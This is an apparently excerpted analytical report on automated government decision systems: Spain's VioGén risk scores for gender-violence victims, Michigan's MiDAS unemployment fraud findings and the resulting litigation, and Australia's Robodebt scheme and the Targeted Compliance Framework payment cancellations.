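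Eticas also concluded that VioGén systematically gave lower scores to women without children. Among the women who were killed, 48 out of 100 with children had received a court order, compared with 6 out of 21 without children. A gap that large could easily arise by chance in groups of this size, and the figures again measure court orders rather than VioGén scores.

The audit's claim that the system gives only as many "extreme" scores as the police have the resources to handle is also overstated. Resources influenced the thresholds, but the number of active cases at medium risk or above rose from about 3,000 in 2015 to almost 9,000 in 2021, so there was no fixed quota for protection.

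### Women killed after a low score

The New York Times had better evidence about scores, from a judicial review of 98 homicides of women whom VioGén had assessed. It found that the software had rated 55 of the women, or 56%, at negligible or low risk. At least 247 women had been killed since 2007 after an assessment, according to government figures in The Star. ABC News gives a total of 274. The lower figure is about three deaths for every 10,000 of the 831,500 women in the system.

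The 56% is not an error rate, because most active cases were at negligible or low risk (87% at the end of 2021). If the score were unrelated to the danger of homicide, we would expect about 85 of the 98 women to have been at those two levels, not 55. On these figures, a woman at medium risk or above was roughly five times as likely to be killed as one below it. The comparison is rough, because the deaths span many years and the 87% comes from one date, but it suggests that the score contains some information about danger.

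Many deaths can follow low scores, even though a low score means an attack is less likely, because so many women receive them. Women with higher scores can be killed too. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes one such death, which a count of low-scoring victims would leave out.

Protection also affects the results. If police guard a woman rated at extreme risk and nobody attacks her, either guarding her prevented an attack or the score was too high, and police cannot tell which.

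Figures on repeat violence are more useful for judging the threshold. According to the Interior Ministry, about 8% of women at negligible risk and 14% at low risk later reported further harm. Applied to the 2021 mix of cases, these rates give the following rough estimate for every 1,000 women:

| Level | Women | Reported further harm |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 453 | 36 |
| Low | 418 | 59 |
| Medium, high or extreme | 129 | unknown, at most 129 |

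About 95 women in the first two groups reported further harm. Even if all 129 women in the third group had also been attacked again, those 95 would make up 42% of repeat victims. The real share below medium would probably be higher, since not all 129 would have been attacked again. The estimate assumes that active cases have the same mix of risk levels as the women behind the ministry's percentages. It also misses women who did not report the later violence.

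With a lower threshold, more of these women would have received the checks and escorts that begin at medium risk. To include them all, police would have had to give medium-level protection to nearly eight times as many women. That is a strong practical reason to have a threshold, but it doesn't justify telling any woman below it that she is safe.

### What women were told and how they could object

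About 35% of the women Eticas interviewed had not been told their risk level. One thought the score calculated how many metres a restraining order covered. A woman who doesn't know her risk level or what it means can't tell the police that the software has underestimated her danger.

The current protocol requires police to tell the woman her risk level, the most important indicators in her case and the specific dangers she faces, in a way that leaves a legal record. They do this when they agree a personal safety plan with her, normally at the first reassessment. At low risk, the 15-day deadline for that reassessment applies only if a court has ordered protection. A woman with a low score and no court order may therefore wait longer to learn why her score is low.

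The protocol's assessment rules include no procedure for a woman who reports violence to appeal her score or have a second officer review it. She can give the police new information about the man she reported or her own circumstances, and they must reassess her case if it could affect the risk. Judges and prosecutors can also request a reassessment.

She may also be able to find a mistake through the court file, because police must send the court a report that marks every indicator as yes, no or unknown. If an officer has marked "no" for death threats but she has threatening messages on her phone, her lawyer can point out the error. In Kent, by contrast, the software hid the score even from the person using it. But a woman in Spain still needs someone to explain the form, and the women Eticas interviewed often had no lawyer until shortly before the hearing.

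A woman can ask a judge for a protection order whatever her score. But judges can take the score into account, so a low rating may count against her both with the police and in court.

### A court orders the state to pay

In September 2016 a woman in Sanlúcar la Mayor, near Seville, asked for protection from her husband. Her request failed because he had no criminal record and officers concluded that she faced little risk, according to The Local's *Spanish court orders compensation for gender victim's family* (2020). The next month he stabbed her to death in front of their two children.

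Spain's National Court held the state liable on 30 September 2020, finding that the Guardia Civil, the national police force that handled her case, had given her "inadequate" protection. The court ordered compensation of €180,000 (€70,000 for each child and €20,000 for each of her parents), The Local reported.

Legal scholars describe the mistake in different ways. Magro Servet (2021), in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control*, treats it as defective control over the risk assessment, which draws attention to the officers who should have checked the result. Estévez Mendoza, in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, refers to liability for a "calculation error", which puts the focus on the result itself. The distinction mattered less for the family, because the state had to pay for the failure of the service as a whole.

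Under the ruling, the state is liable for a death after a low score only if the family can connect the death to a failure by the authorities. It is hard to prove that more protection would have saved the victim. One proposal is to treat the failure as a lost chance of survival and base compensation on the probability that proper protection would have worked. That would require much better evidence about how well each level of protection works.

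### The ministry's and developers' case

The ministry argues mainly that police cannot guard every woman who reports violence and should give the most protection to those in most danger. A common questionnaire also makes the assessment less dependent on which officer is on duty. Eticas accepts that limited resources make risk assessment necessary. Its interviews also show why consistency matters. One woman was turned away by a police station and travelled to another city to report her partner. Officers in the second city assessed her, and the software rated her at high risk.

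The developers built and tested an earlier version of the VPR using data on 3,907 women who reported violence in the autumn of 2015, following them until the end of April 2016. They built the model on 60% of the sample and properly tested it on the rest, which it had not seen before. However, the follow-up lasted only about five to seven months, and the test, like the ministry's later figures, counted only violence known to the authorities.

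The developers reported that the homicide scale identified 84% of the homicide cases in their study and correctly cleared 60% of the others. Those results are well above chance, but homicide is so rare that almost none of the women flagged would be killed. Among 10,000 women of whom three would be killed, a scale with that accuracy would flag two or three of the three and about 4,000 of the rest. A flag may justify a forensic assessment or a closer look, but police could not give all 4,000 women a permanent guard.

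Like Kent's tests, these studies did not compare the score with officers' unaided predictions, so they do not show that VioGén is better than police judgment. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) uses VioGén's data to propose an alternative model that apparently performs better than the current one. Eticas notes that researchers cannot ethically withhold the system from some women to measure its effect. But they could ask officers to record their own estimate before seeing the score and later compare the two, without denying anyone protection.

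Juan José López-Ossorio, one of the developers, told ABC News that the technology must keep improving, and other institutions with it, because risk changes over time. That is a fair reason not to blame the score for every death, but it also makes prompt reassessment more important.

### VioGén 2

The ministry introduced a new technical platform, VioGén 2, in October 2024, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). The revised protocol took effect in mid-2025.

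Its most visible change was to abolish the "negligible" level and move women with that rating to "low". The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad explained that the old label had seemed to contradict the facts when serious attacks followed. The change answers a complaint from victims' organisations, which had argued that reporting a violent man is dangerous in itself.

The new label brings less extra protection than it suggests. According to the Ministerio de Igualdad's *Atención policial*, women rated "negligible" risk used to receive the same police measures as anyone else who reported a crime, plus a review every three months. Under the new rules, a low-risk woman without court measures still waits up to 90 days between routine reassessments. The old limit at low risk was 60 days, as Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues record, so a woman who would already have been rated "low" and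 has no court measures can now wait 30 days longer. For a woman with court measures who would have been rated "negligible", the maximum wait is now 30 days shorter.

The change will also make future results harder to compare with past ones. Because the new rules no longer include a "negligible" rating, no woman assessed under them can be counted as killed after receiving one, whether or not the software has become better at recognising danger.

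VioGén 2 does not use machine learning, and its thresholds do not adjust themselves as cases accumulate. Even so, *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) considers it likely to fall into the EU's stricter "high-risk" category because police use it to assess who may become a victim of crime.

The ministry has since hired researchers at Miguel Hernández University to review and improve the system's risk instruments, according to Ground News' *The New Viogen-2 System Will Improve Risk Assessment in Gender-Based Violence*. They may get the data access that Eticas lacked, but because they were also hired to help develop VioGén 2, their review would not be the independent audit that Eticas had requested.

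## Michigan: unemployment fraud findings issued without a caseworker

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency sent questionnaires to people it suspected of benefit fraud. If someone did not answer in time, software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) recorded that they had committed fraud. People found guilty had to repay their benefits, usually with a penalty several times as large.

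Five of them sued officials and contractors in March 2017. The lawsuit, known as *Cahoo* after the lead plaintiff, ended almost seven years later without a trial, but its contracts, testimony and case files show in unusual detail how the findings were made.

### How a mismatch became a finding of fraud

MiDAS followed "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency had written. It was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in a December 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*.

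A case could start when a former employer disputed a claim, for example by saying that the worker had quit. It could also start when MiDAS compared a person's benefits with her recorded wages. The wage records covered a full quarter, so the software divided the total by 13 and treated the result as her pay for every week. A partial dissent in the 2023 appeal ruling, FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, gives the example of a woman who draws benefits in January and earns $1,300 in a new job in March. MiDAS would show her earning $100 a week in January, when she was claiming benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on similar averaging.

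Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs, received a notice that said she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks, which suggests that the software had averaged her pay. For those weeks, the agency demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of $18,824.

After flagging a case, MiDAS sent the questionnaire. It asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, but the software ignored a "no". The result depended on a second question, about why she believed she was entitled to benefits:

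| Answer | Result |
|---|---|
| She needed the money, or someone else had filed or certified the claim for her | Fraud |
| She had not yet been paid when she reported, gave net instead of gross pay, misunderstood the rules, or thought her employer would report her earnings | Repayment, but no fraud |
| "Other" | Case left the automatic process |
| No reply by the deadline | Fraud |

Someone who had reported her earnings correctly could give no accurate answer except "other". According to the district court, people with electronic accounts had 10 days to reply and those who used paper had 14. But the form quoted in the dissent allowed only 10 days from the mailing date, including the time the reply spent in the mail.

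MiDAS usually issued its findings at night. In two of the plaintiffs' cases, it moved the file from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. It then sent notices demanding payment. If the person neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, MiDAS intercepted her state and federal tax refunds. If these did not cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages.

The penalty for an overpayment of $500 or more was four times the overpayment. Someone who had received $600 too much would owe $3,000. With interest at 1% a month, compounded daily on the whole sum as the dissent calculates it, the debt would reach about $4,850 after four years.

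### What the law required people to be told

The US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law, and courts treat unemployment benefits as property for this purpose. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required states to hold a hearing before stopping a person's welfare payments. Other rulings require notice that is reasonably likely to reach the person and describes the alleged misconduct precisely enough for them to answer it. To decide how much procedure is required, courts weigh what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake, the value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government.

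In a second opinion, also titled *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* and issued in March 2021, Lawson found that the MiDAS questionnaire was far from adequate. It began, "A question of eligibility and/or qualification has been raised on this claim." It warned of penalties for intentional false statements, but did not say what the agency suspected or that it would treat silence as fraud. The word "fraud" did not appear. Lawson thought that adding a basic reason would add little burden, while a wrong finding could deprive an unemployed person of the money she lived on.

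The agency's previous questionnaire was better. In one case, it stated that the claimant's employer had supplied evidence of an overpayment, which would lead to a finding of "misrepresentation (FRAUD)". The claimant understood the accusation and wrote back. The agency replaced this questionnaire with a form that had multiple-choice answers MiDAS could process.

After the finding, the agency sent the person two documents with the same title and form number. In one, it explained why it thought she had been overpaid. In the other, it accused her of having "intentionally misled and/or concealed information", but gave no grounds for believing this was intentional. It did not mention in either document that she could appeal after 30 days if she had good cause.

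### Notices that did not reach people

MiDAS searched up to six years of past claims, so many of the accused had stopped claiming months or years earlier. Those who had chosen electronic contact received a generic email asking them to check their account, where the agency had posted the full notice. Others got letters at whatever address was in the database. According to the dissent, thousands of these letters came back undelivered and the agency did not follow them up. State auditors found that over 90% of calls to the number on the notices went unanswered.

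Michelle Davison's notice of ineligibility came back to the agency in November 2014. She phoned the next month with a new address, but the agency never resent the questionnaire. Two weeks after her call, it issued a fraud finding against her. She says she learned of the finding only when the government intercepted her tax refund. She appealed late and won in May 2017.

The agency argued in its defence that claimants had chosen how to receive messages and had agreed to keep their details up to date. Patti Jo Cahoo's case partly supports this. She had stopped receiving benefits in June 2013, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her account the following May. She said she was unaware of it, but someone opened the account 22 times before the finding a year later, and she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. Her case is therefore weak evidence that notices failed to arrive. It more strongly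 suggests that a former claimant had little reason to read further when an email did not mention fraud.

Whether the agency's procedure was fair was a separate question from whether its fraud findings were correct. Lawson dismissed Hyon Pak's claim because Pak had received and answered the old, clearer forms, even though the agency later reversed its fraud findings against him. Cole and Kristen Mendyk had conceded fraud in settlements with the agency but could still argue that it had treated them unfairly, although their admissions would affect any damages.

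### Caseworkers who applied the same rules

The contractors argued that MiDAS had not decided most of the plaintiffs' cases, and they had some evidence for this. In Davison's file, employees' names appear beside every step but one in the relevant period.

The district court replied that this made little difference, because employees used the same logic trees. If a claimant had not answered the questionnaire, the rules required both the software and caseworkers to find fraud. A caseworker who followed the rules could not conclude that Davison had moved and never seen the form, and so had even less freedom than the sergeant in the burglary example, who could override the recommendation.

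CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy that advised the agency, had suggested instead that MiDAS recommend a decision and an examiner review it. This might have caught some obvious mistakes, but examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with MiDAS, so agreeing would have been easier, as it was for the sergeant. CSG had separately urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the consequences seemed too harsh.

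### Where the 93% figure comes from

Most accounts of MiDAS cite a review of about 22,000 automated fraud findings, 93% of which turned out not to involve fraud. Justia's summary of *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) attributes the review to Michigan's Auditor General. The appeals court relied on the figure that year when it let the lawsuit continue.

The attribution to the Auditor General is doubtful. The plaintiffs' lawyers conceded in November 2019 that the state had never produced the Auditor General's report they had cited, and that they had taken their figures from 2016 and 2017 news articles. The review was more likely the agency's own. By October 2016 the agency was reconsidering automated findings after a US Department of Labor investigation. The settlement of an earlier lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, then committed it to reviewing the fraud findings from the period of automation.

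If the number is right, about 20,900 of the 22,427 findings were wrong. That is plausible given how the system worked. The Labor Department found that most of the automated findings were based on a failure to reply. Not replying is poor evidence that someone lied, and MiDAS could not assess intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake.

But the 93% covers only the decisions in the review. According to state evidence, MiDAS played some part in 67,740 fraud decisions, three times the number reviewed. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that at least half of the 67,740 were faulty. If these figures are correct, at least 29% of the decisions outside the review were wrong too, but the lawyers' figure is a litigant's estimate. A person cleared of fraud might also have received too much through an honest mistake and still have had to repay it, without the penalty.

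Unlike the closure of a burglary case, a fraud finding can at least be checked years later, because a caseworker can compare it with pay slips and an employer's answers.

### The officials who ran the agency

The United Auto Workers union, a legal charity and several accused people brought the *Zynda* suit against agency personnel. They did not ask for damages, so people who wanted compensation had to seek it by other means. The state settled in February 2017 and said the deal formalized what it had been doing since 2015, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud cases* (2017).

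The *Cahoo* plaintiffs sued 19 agency employees and three contractors. The employees claimed qualified immunity, which protects individual officials from damages unless they break a clearly established rule that a reasonable official would have known. They pointed out that no court had ruled on such a system. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, rejected this argument, observing that "MiDAS did not create itself". It held that officials could not escape responsibility by blaming a computer system they had introduced and supervised.

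Few of the individual defendants stayed in the case. The court dropped Clayton Tierney, who had led the project, because the complaint described his job but alleged no specific actions by him. In 2021 it cleared three managers, who were responsible for collections, bankruptcy and criminal investigation, because nobody had shown that they designed the forms or rules. That left Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became the agency's director six months after MiDAS started, and Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed its policy group.

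In his defence, Geskey testified that he had repeatedly advised against the rules for finding fraud and that the agency had ignored him. In Moffett-Massey's defence, she switched off the automated findings in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. When the Labor Department warned her the next month that software could not make these determinations, she answered that no regulation forbade it. The department formally concluded in November that the agency had violated federal law. Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and determine the facts, and Lawson thought it obvious that MiDAS was not such a representative.

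The trial judge let the claims over the questionnaires and notices go to a jury, but in 2023 a divided Sixth Circuit granted both officials immunity. The judges disagreed about when the plaintiffs lost their property. The majority held that this happened when the state took their refunds or wages, or refused them new benefits. By then, the state had sent each of them notices and given them a chance to appeal, and no earlier case had clearly established that this was inadequate. The dissenting judge thought they lost it when the state issued the fraud finding, which imposed a debt and barred them from future benefits. On that view, the questionnaire was their only chance to defend themselves beforehand.

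The majority's reasoning depends heavily on an appeal that many people did not know they needed. But it also rejected complaints about undelivered letters and unanswered phones for the narrower reason that nobody had presented evidence connecting these two officials to those failures. The majority agreed that letting software judge a claimant's intent made no sense, but insisted that "Technology has nothing to do with it" and that it would have ruled the same way if agency staff had done everything by hand.

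### The contractors

FAST Enterprises built MiDAS under a 2011 contract. The company said it had only coded, in good faith, the rules the agency supplied, and that the law did not prohibit automated findings at the time. CSG, which also managed the project, said it had only given advice and kept the work on schedule. Both companies argued that the agency alone was responsible.

Private companies cannot claim qualified immunity, although they can defend themselves by showing that they relied in good faith on the law as it stood. The district court held that FAST had relied on the agency's instructions rather than on the law. FAST had also promised that its letter templates would meet federal and state requirements. CSG had helped write the request for bids, which called for a system able to decide cases "without staff intervention". Someone who acts through another party can still be liable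 if the harm was foreseeable, and Lawson thought a jury could find that it was.

The four remaining plaintiffs dropped the case in January 2024, before a jury heard it (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). They received $180,000 between them, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Lawyers for both companies said the plaintiffs had settled because they would have lost at trial, and FAST claimed the plaintiffs had conceded that the company was not responsible. The 2021 ruling therefore shows how a contractor might become liable for a government system, but it does not establish that either company was liable.

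### The state pays

In a separate lawsuit, Grant Bauserman and others sued the state agency itself in Michigan's courts for violating the due-process clause of the state constitution. The agency argued that the constitution gave the plaintiffs no right to claim damages.

The Michigan Supreme Court ruled against the agency by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The court held that people can claim damages when the state violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or that branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* notes that the state cannot use governmental immunity as a defence to such claims.

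The ruling was notable because the US Supreme Court had just taken the opposite approach. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) explains that federal judges will now almost never award damages under the US Constitution unless Congress has authorised the claim. The ruling also suited the facts of MiDAS better than *Cahoo* did, because Bauserman was suing the agency for the system as a whole and did not have to prove which official had approved a form or ignored a returned letter.

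The parties announced a $20 million settlement in October 2022. The Court of Claims gave final approval on 29 January 2024, with payments due in the first quarter of that year, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* quotes the claimants' lawyer, Michael Pitt, telling Bridge Michigan that they would receive "more than 100 percent of their losses", with extra for those who had suffered a traumatic event. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) had reported that about 40,000 workers could sue. An equal split among that many would give each only $500, so Pitt presumably meant a smaller group who had lost money.

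One of the three original plaintiffs got nothing because he had filed too late, a serious risk when people learn of a computer's decision long after it was made. Pitt blamed "the use of algorithms instead of people". The agency's director, Julia Dale, cited the "limitations of our existing computer system", although the agency had written the rules that the system applied.

### Human review since MiDAS

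Michigan has since outlawed fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. But if a caseworker only has to confirm that nobody returned the questionnaire, a finding like Davison's could still happen. The Labor Department's 2015 warning set a better standard by calling for a complete investigation before any finding of fraud, including a chance for the claimant to rebut the allegations.

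An Auditor General's report of April 2016 also called for more than a human decision-maker. It found that the agency had serious problems obtaining the information it needed to decide some claims accurately, and said it should give claimants the facts and reasoning behind its suspicions. A caseworker with only an employer's accusation and an unanswered form cannot decide a claim much more accurately than MiDAS did.

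Later audits have pushed the agency to catch more improper payments. Bridge Michigan reported that a December 2023 audit identified more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes. Automated matching is well suited to finding such cases, since a death record needs little interpretation, but it cannot determine whether a living claimant lied about her reasons for leaving a job.

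The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency also continued to collect money before hearing claimants after the automated findings had ended. Its *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) invited workers to reclaim pandemic-era benefits they had repaid before the agency resolved their protests and appeals. *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit* (2025), also from the agency, reports that by May 2025 a judge had ordered an end to a pause on collections, so the agency could again pursue overpayments on regular and pandemic claims. The agency promised clear guidance to anyone it asked to repay.

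The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) describes similar problems in Rhode Island, Arkansas and Idaho, where officials also automated benefits to save time and money. Federal rules require a public employee to establish the facts and decide eligibility for unemployment benefits. That rule helps someone in Davison's position only if the employee notices the returned letter and can act on it.

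## Australia: Robodebt and the automatic cancellation of benefits

Australia's federal government has twice had to compensate benefit recipients after using software to unlawfully demand or withhold money. According to the trade publication Mortgage Business, Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. That is roughly A$4,000 each. Between April 2022 and July 2024, a different system cancelled the payments of 964 job seekers, although nobody had considered whether they should lose them, as the law required.

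Robodebt relied on a calculation that was bound to produce false debts. The fault in the job seekers' system was simpler. Nobody had updated the software after Parliament changed the law.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

People on Australian benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment for each fortnight depends on what they earned in it. Tax records often show only what an employer paid over a year. To compare the two, Robodebt used income averaging, which spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights, much as MiDAS spread quarterly wages over 13 weeks in Michigan.

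Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| Each fortnight on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
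| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |
| Total over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She owes nothing, but the system shows a debt of A$5,850 because it counts half of her wages as earned in months when she had no job.

Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who reported on the method for the public inquiry into Robodebt, explained on Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits don't have steady earnings. Students were especially exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. If someone in the example above earns A$200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next, the average is A$100, and the system calculates no deduction.

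### How the recipient came to carry the burden of proof

A mismatch between tax records and reported earnings is a fair reason to ask questions. Before Robodebt, officials who found one often asked the employer for pay records. Under the new scheme, they asked the recipient to explain it instead. If recipients did not reply or could not produce payslips, the system used the average.

The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Someone contacted in 2016 might therefore need payslips from a casual job she had left five years earlier, with an employer that no longer existed. Unlike the department, she had no legal power to demand records from employers.

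The law required an official to be satisfied that a debt existed before demanding repayment, and an average could not show that for someone with uneven earnings. But in practice, the department treated the debt as real until the recipient disproved it. Some people paid because they assumed the government's figures must be right.

The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme heard from mothers whose children died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

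### The rulings that did not stop it, and the one that did

Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could reconsider welfare decisions. According to Community Legal Centres Australia, the tribunal's first tier rejected the use of averaging in numerous cases, but the scheme continued. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, and each settled only one person's debt, so the department could accept a loss in one case and keep using averaging for everyone else.

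The government had taken Deanna Amato's tax refund towards an alleged debt, and she challenged the debt in the Federal Court. On 27 November 2019, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the government consented to orders declaring the debt invalid. It accepted that the averaged figures could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the money. Because the government conceded, there was no contested hearing, but the same reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging alone. Earlier that month, the government had announced that it would stop raising such debts.

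The government then refunded or cancelled the debts. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement that added A$112 million, or less than A$300 each if divided equally among 400,000 people. After the Royal Commission reported, members of the class sought more, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

### What the Royal Commission found

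The Royal Commission, led by the former Queensland chief justice Catherine Holmes, reported on 7 July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Holmes's preface (reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023) calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". She had expected to learn how a government came to adopt this method, and was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

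The Department of Human Services devised the scheme, and the Minister for Social Services proposed it as a measure in the 2015 budget, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Lawyers in the minister's department had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal to cabinet nevertheless indicated that no new legislation was necessary.

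The Commission found that the minister, Scott Morrison, had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had apparently changed. Morrison, who later became prime minister, rejected the finding. The Commission also concluded that the head of the Department of Human Services knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. In 2018 a law firm wrote draft advice that averaging was unlawful. The Department of Social Services left it in draft, and the scheme continued.

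The Commission also criticised bodies that were supposed to catch such failures, including the offices of the Information Commissioner and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies (*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, barnoldlaw legal blog, 2023).

In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times in connection with Robodebt. It could recommend penalties such as fines and demotions for those still in the public service, but not for those who had left.

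### "Must" becomes "may"

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes a similar failure on a smaller scale. Many job seekers have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks in return for benefits, and private employment agencies set most of these requirements. Since July 2018 the government has enforced them through the Targeted Compliance Framework. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the rules, and Services Australia, the federal payments agency, applies the penalties.

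A job seeker who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After three demerits, her employment agency interviews her to check that its requirements suit her circumstances, and after five, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If Services Australia finds that she can meet the requirements, she enters the "penalty zone". Her first failure there costs her one week's payment and her second costs two weeks'. After the third, she loses the benefit, and must wait four weeks and apply again. At the ordinary rates in August 2025, those four weeks would have cost her between A$1,430 and A$1,673. The Ombudsman points out that the payment was already below the poverty line.

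Until April 2022, the law said the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel the benefit of a person in the penalty zone who had persistently failed to meet her obligations and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may". The decision-maker still had to consider whether the person had an excuse, but now also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. The bill's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment and turns up later that day.

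The software did not change. A Services Australia officer considered the excuse and, if she rejected it, recorded the failure, and the system immediately cancelled the payment. She could not use the system to reject the excuse but decide that cancellation was too harsh, and the Ombudsman found that officers did not consider whether it was too harsh outside the system either.

An official had therefore looked at each of these cases and could save someone's benefit by accepting an excuse, which is more power than Michigan's caseworkers had over an unanswered questionnaire. But the official considered only one of the two questions that the law required, so all 964 cancellations were unlawful, even though the agency could truthfully say that a person had been involved in each.

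An officer who had considered each person's circumstances might still have cancelled many of the payments, so some of the 964 outcomes may have been right. When the Ombudsman reported, DEWR was reviewing each decision and had begun arranging compensation.

### Why nobody noticed

DEWR had instructed the drafters of the amendment but made no changes to its own procedures because, it told the Ombudsman, the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that the department's lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment. The lawyers said they had never designed the amendment to support automated decisions.

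Services Australia nearly caught the mistake in April 2021, when its staff saw a draft of the bill and asked what removing "must" would mean. They called it "critically important" to discuss this and their other questions, and the two agencies met four days later. DEWR then wrote that the bill would support existing processes rather than change them. The Ombudsman found no evidence that Services Australia raised the point again.

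Later checks were unlikely to find the problem. DEWR's reviews mainly covered individual decisions, and it tested the software against its own business rules. Software that followed those rules would pass even if the rules no longer matched the law. The Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had checked the system against the amended Act.

The system had other faults. Two programming errors kept 1,165 job seekers in the penalty zone too long. Repairing them caused a third error, which led to 99 wrongful penalties against 73 people. A fourth put 88 people in the penalty zone before Services Australia had finished assessing them. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte, which had reviewed the system, concluded that it could give no assurance about the system's decisions. Deloitte described the software as increasingly unstable, which suggests that adding a box for the missing question would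 not have been enough.

### Ten months from warning to pause

Outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter spotted the problem in September 2023, two months after the Royal Commission's report. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024, without a public announcement, and briefed the Ombudsman in late November.

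DEWR's best defence is that the legal position was uncertain at first. The Ombudsman accepted that it was unclear whether the department should have paused cancellations in September 2023, but thought the department knew enough to act once it had the draft. He concluded that by continuing, DEWR had passed the risk of being wrong to job seekers. If the 964 cancellations were spread evenly over the period, about 350 came after the lawyers' warning.

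After the pause, the system cancelled 45 people's payments under a separate rule because they had not met a "reconnection requirement" within four weeks. DEWR paused those cancellations in September 2024. In March 2025 it also paused both temporary reductions for persistent failures and penalties for people who refused or lost a job.

The Ombudsman made seven recommendations, including that DEWR not resume cancellations for persistent failures until its systems complied with the law. The department accepted all seven on the day he published the report, according to DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

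### Cancellations resume in October 2026

In December 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) addressed compensation and the private employment agencies. According to ACOSS (2025), the national council of welfare organisations, the agencies were failing to record people's full circumstances properly, which led to wrongful suspensions and cancellations. These gaps limit what a Services Australia officer can put right. If the agency never recorded that a client was sleeping in her car, an officer who reads the file carefully before deciding may still cancel her payment.

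In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations that applied to it. The Point (2026) reported that the government also budgeted A$44 million to fix known faults in the system and for related work, most of it for "human decision-makers".

On 19 October 2026, DEWR's secretary announced that powers to cancel payments would return a week later, according to the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026). The centre and four other organisations, all members of DEWR's reference group on the framework, objected that the department had not shown how it had fixed unfair and unlawful decision-making. They also doubted that it had enough staff to handle the extra calls. Cancellations resumed despite these warnings (The Point, *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful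 payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards*, 2026). In Victoria, members of the Australian Unemployed Workers' Union, including the local members covered in Wardley's *Payment cancellations hitting local welfare recipients hard its claimed* (2026), joined a statewide protest campaign.

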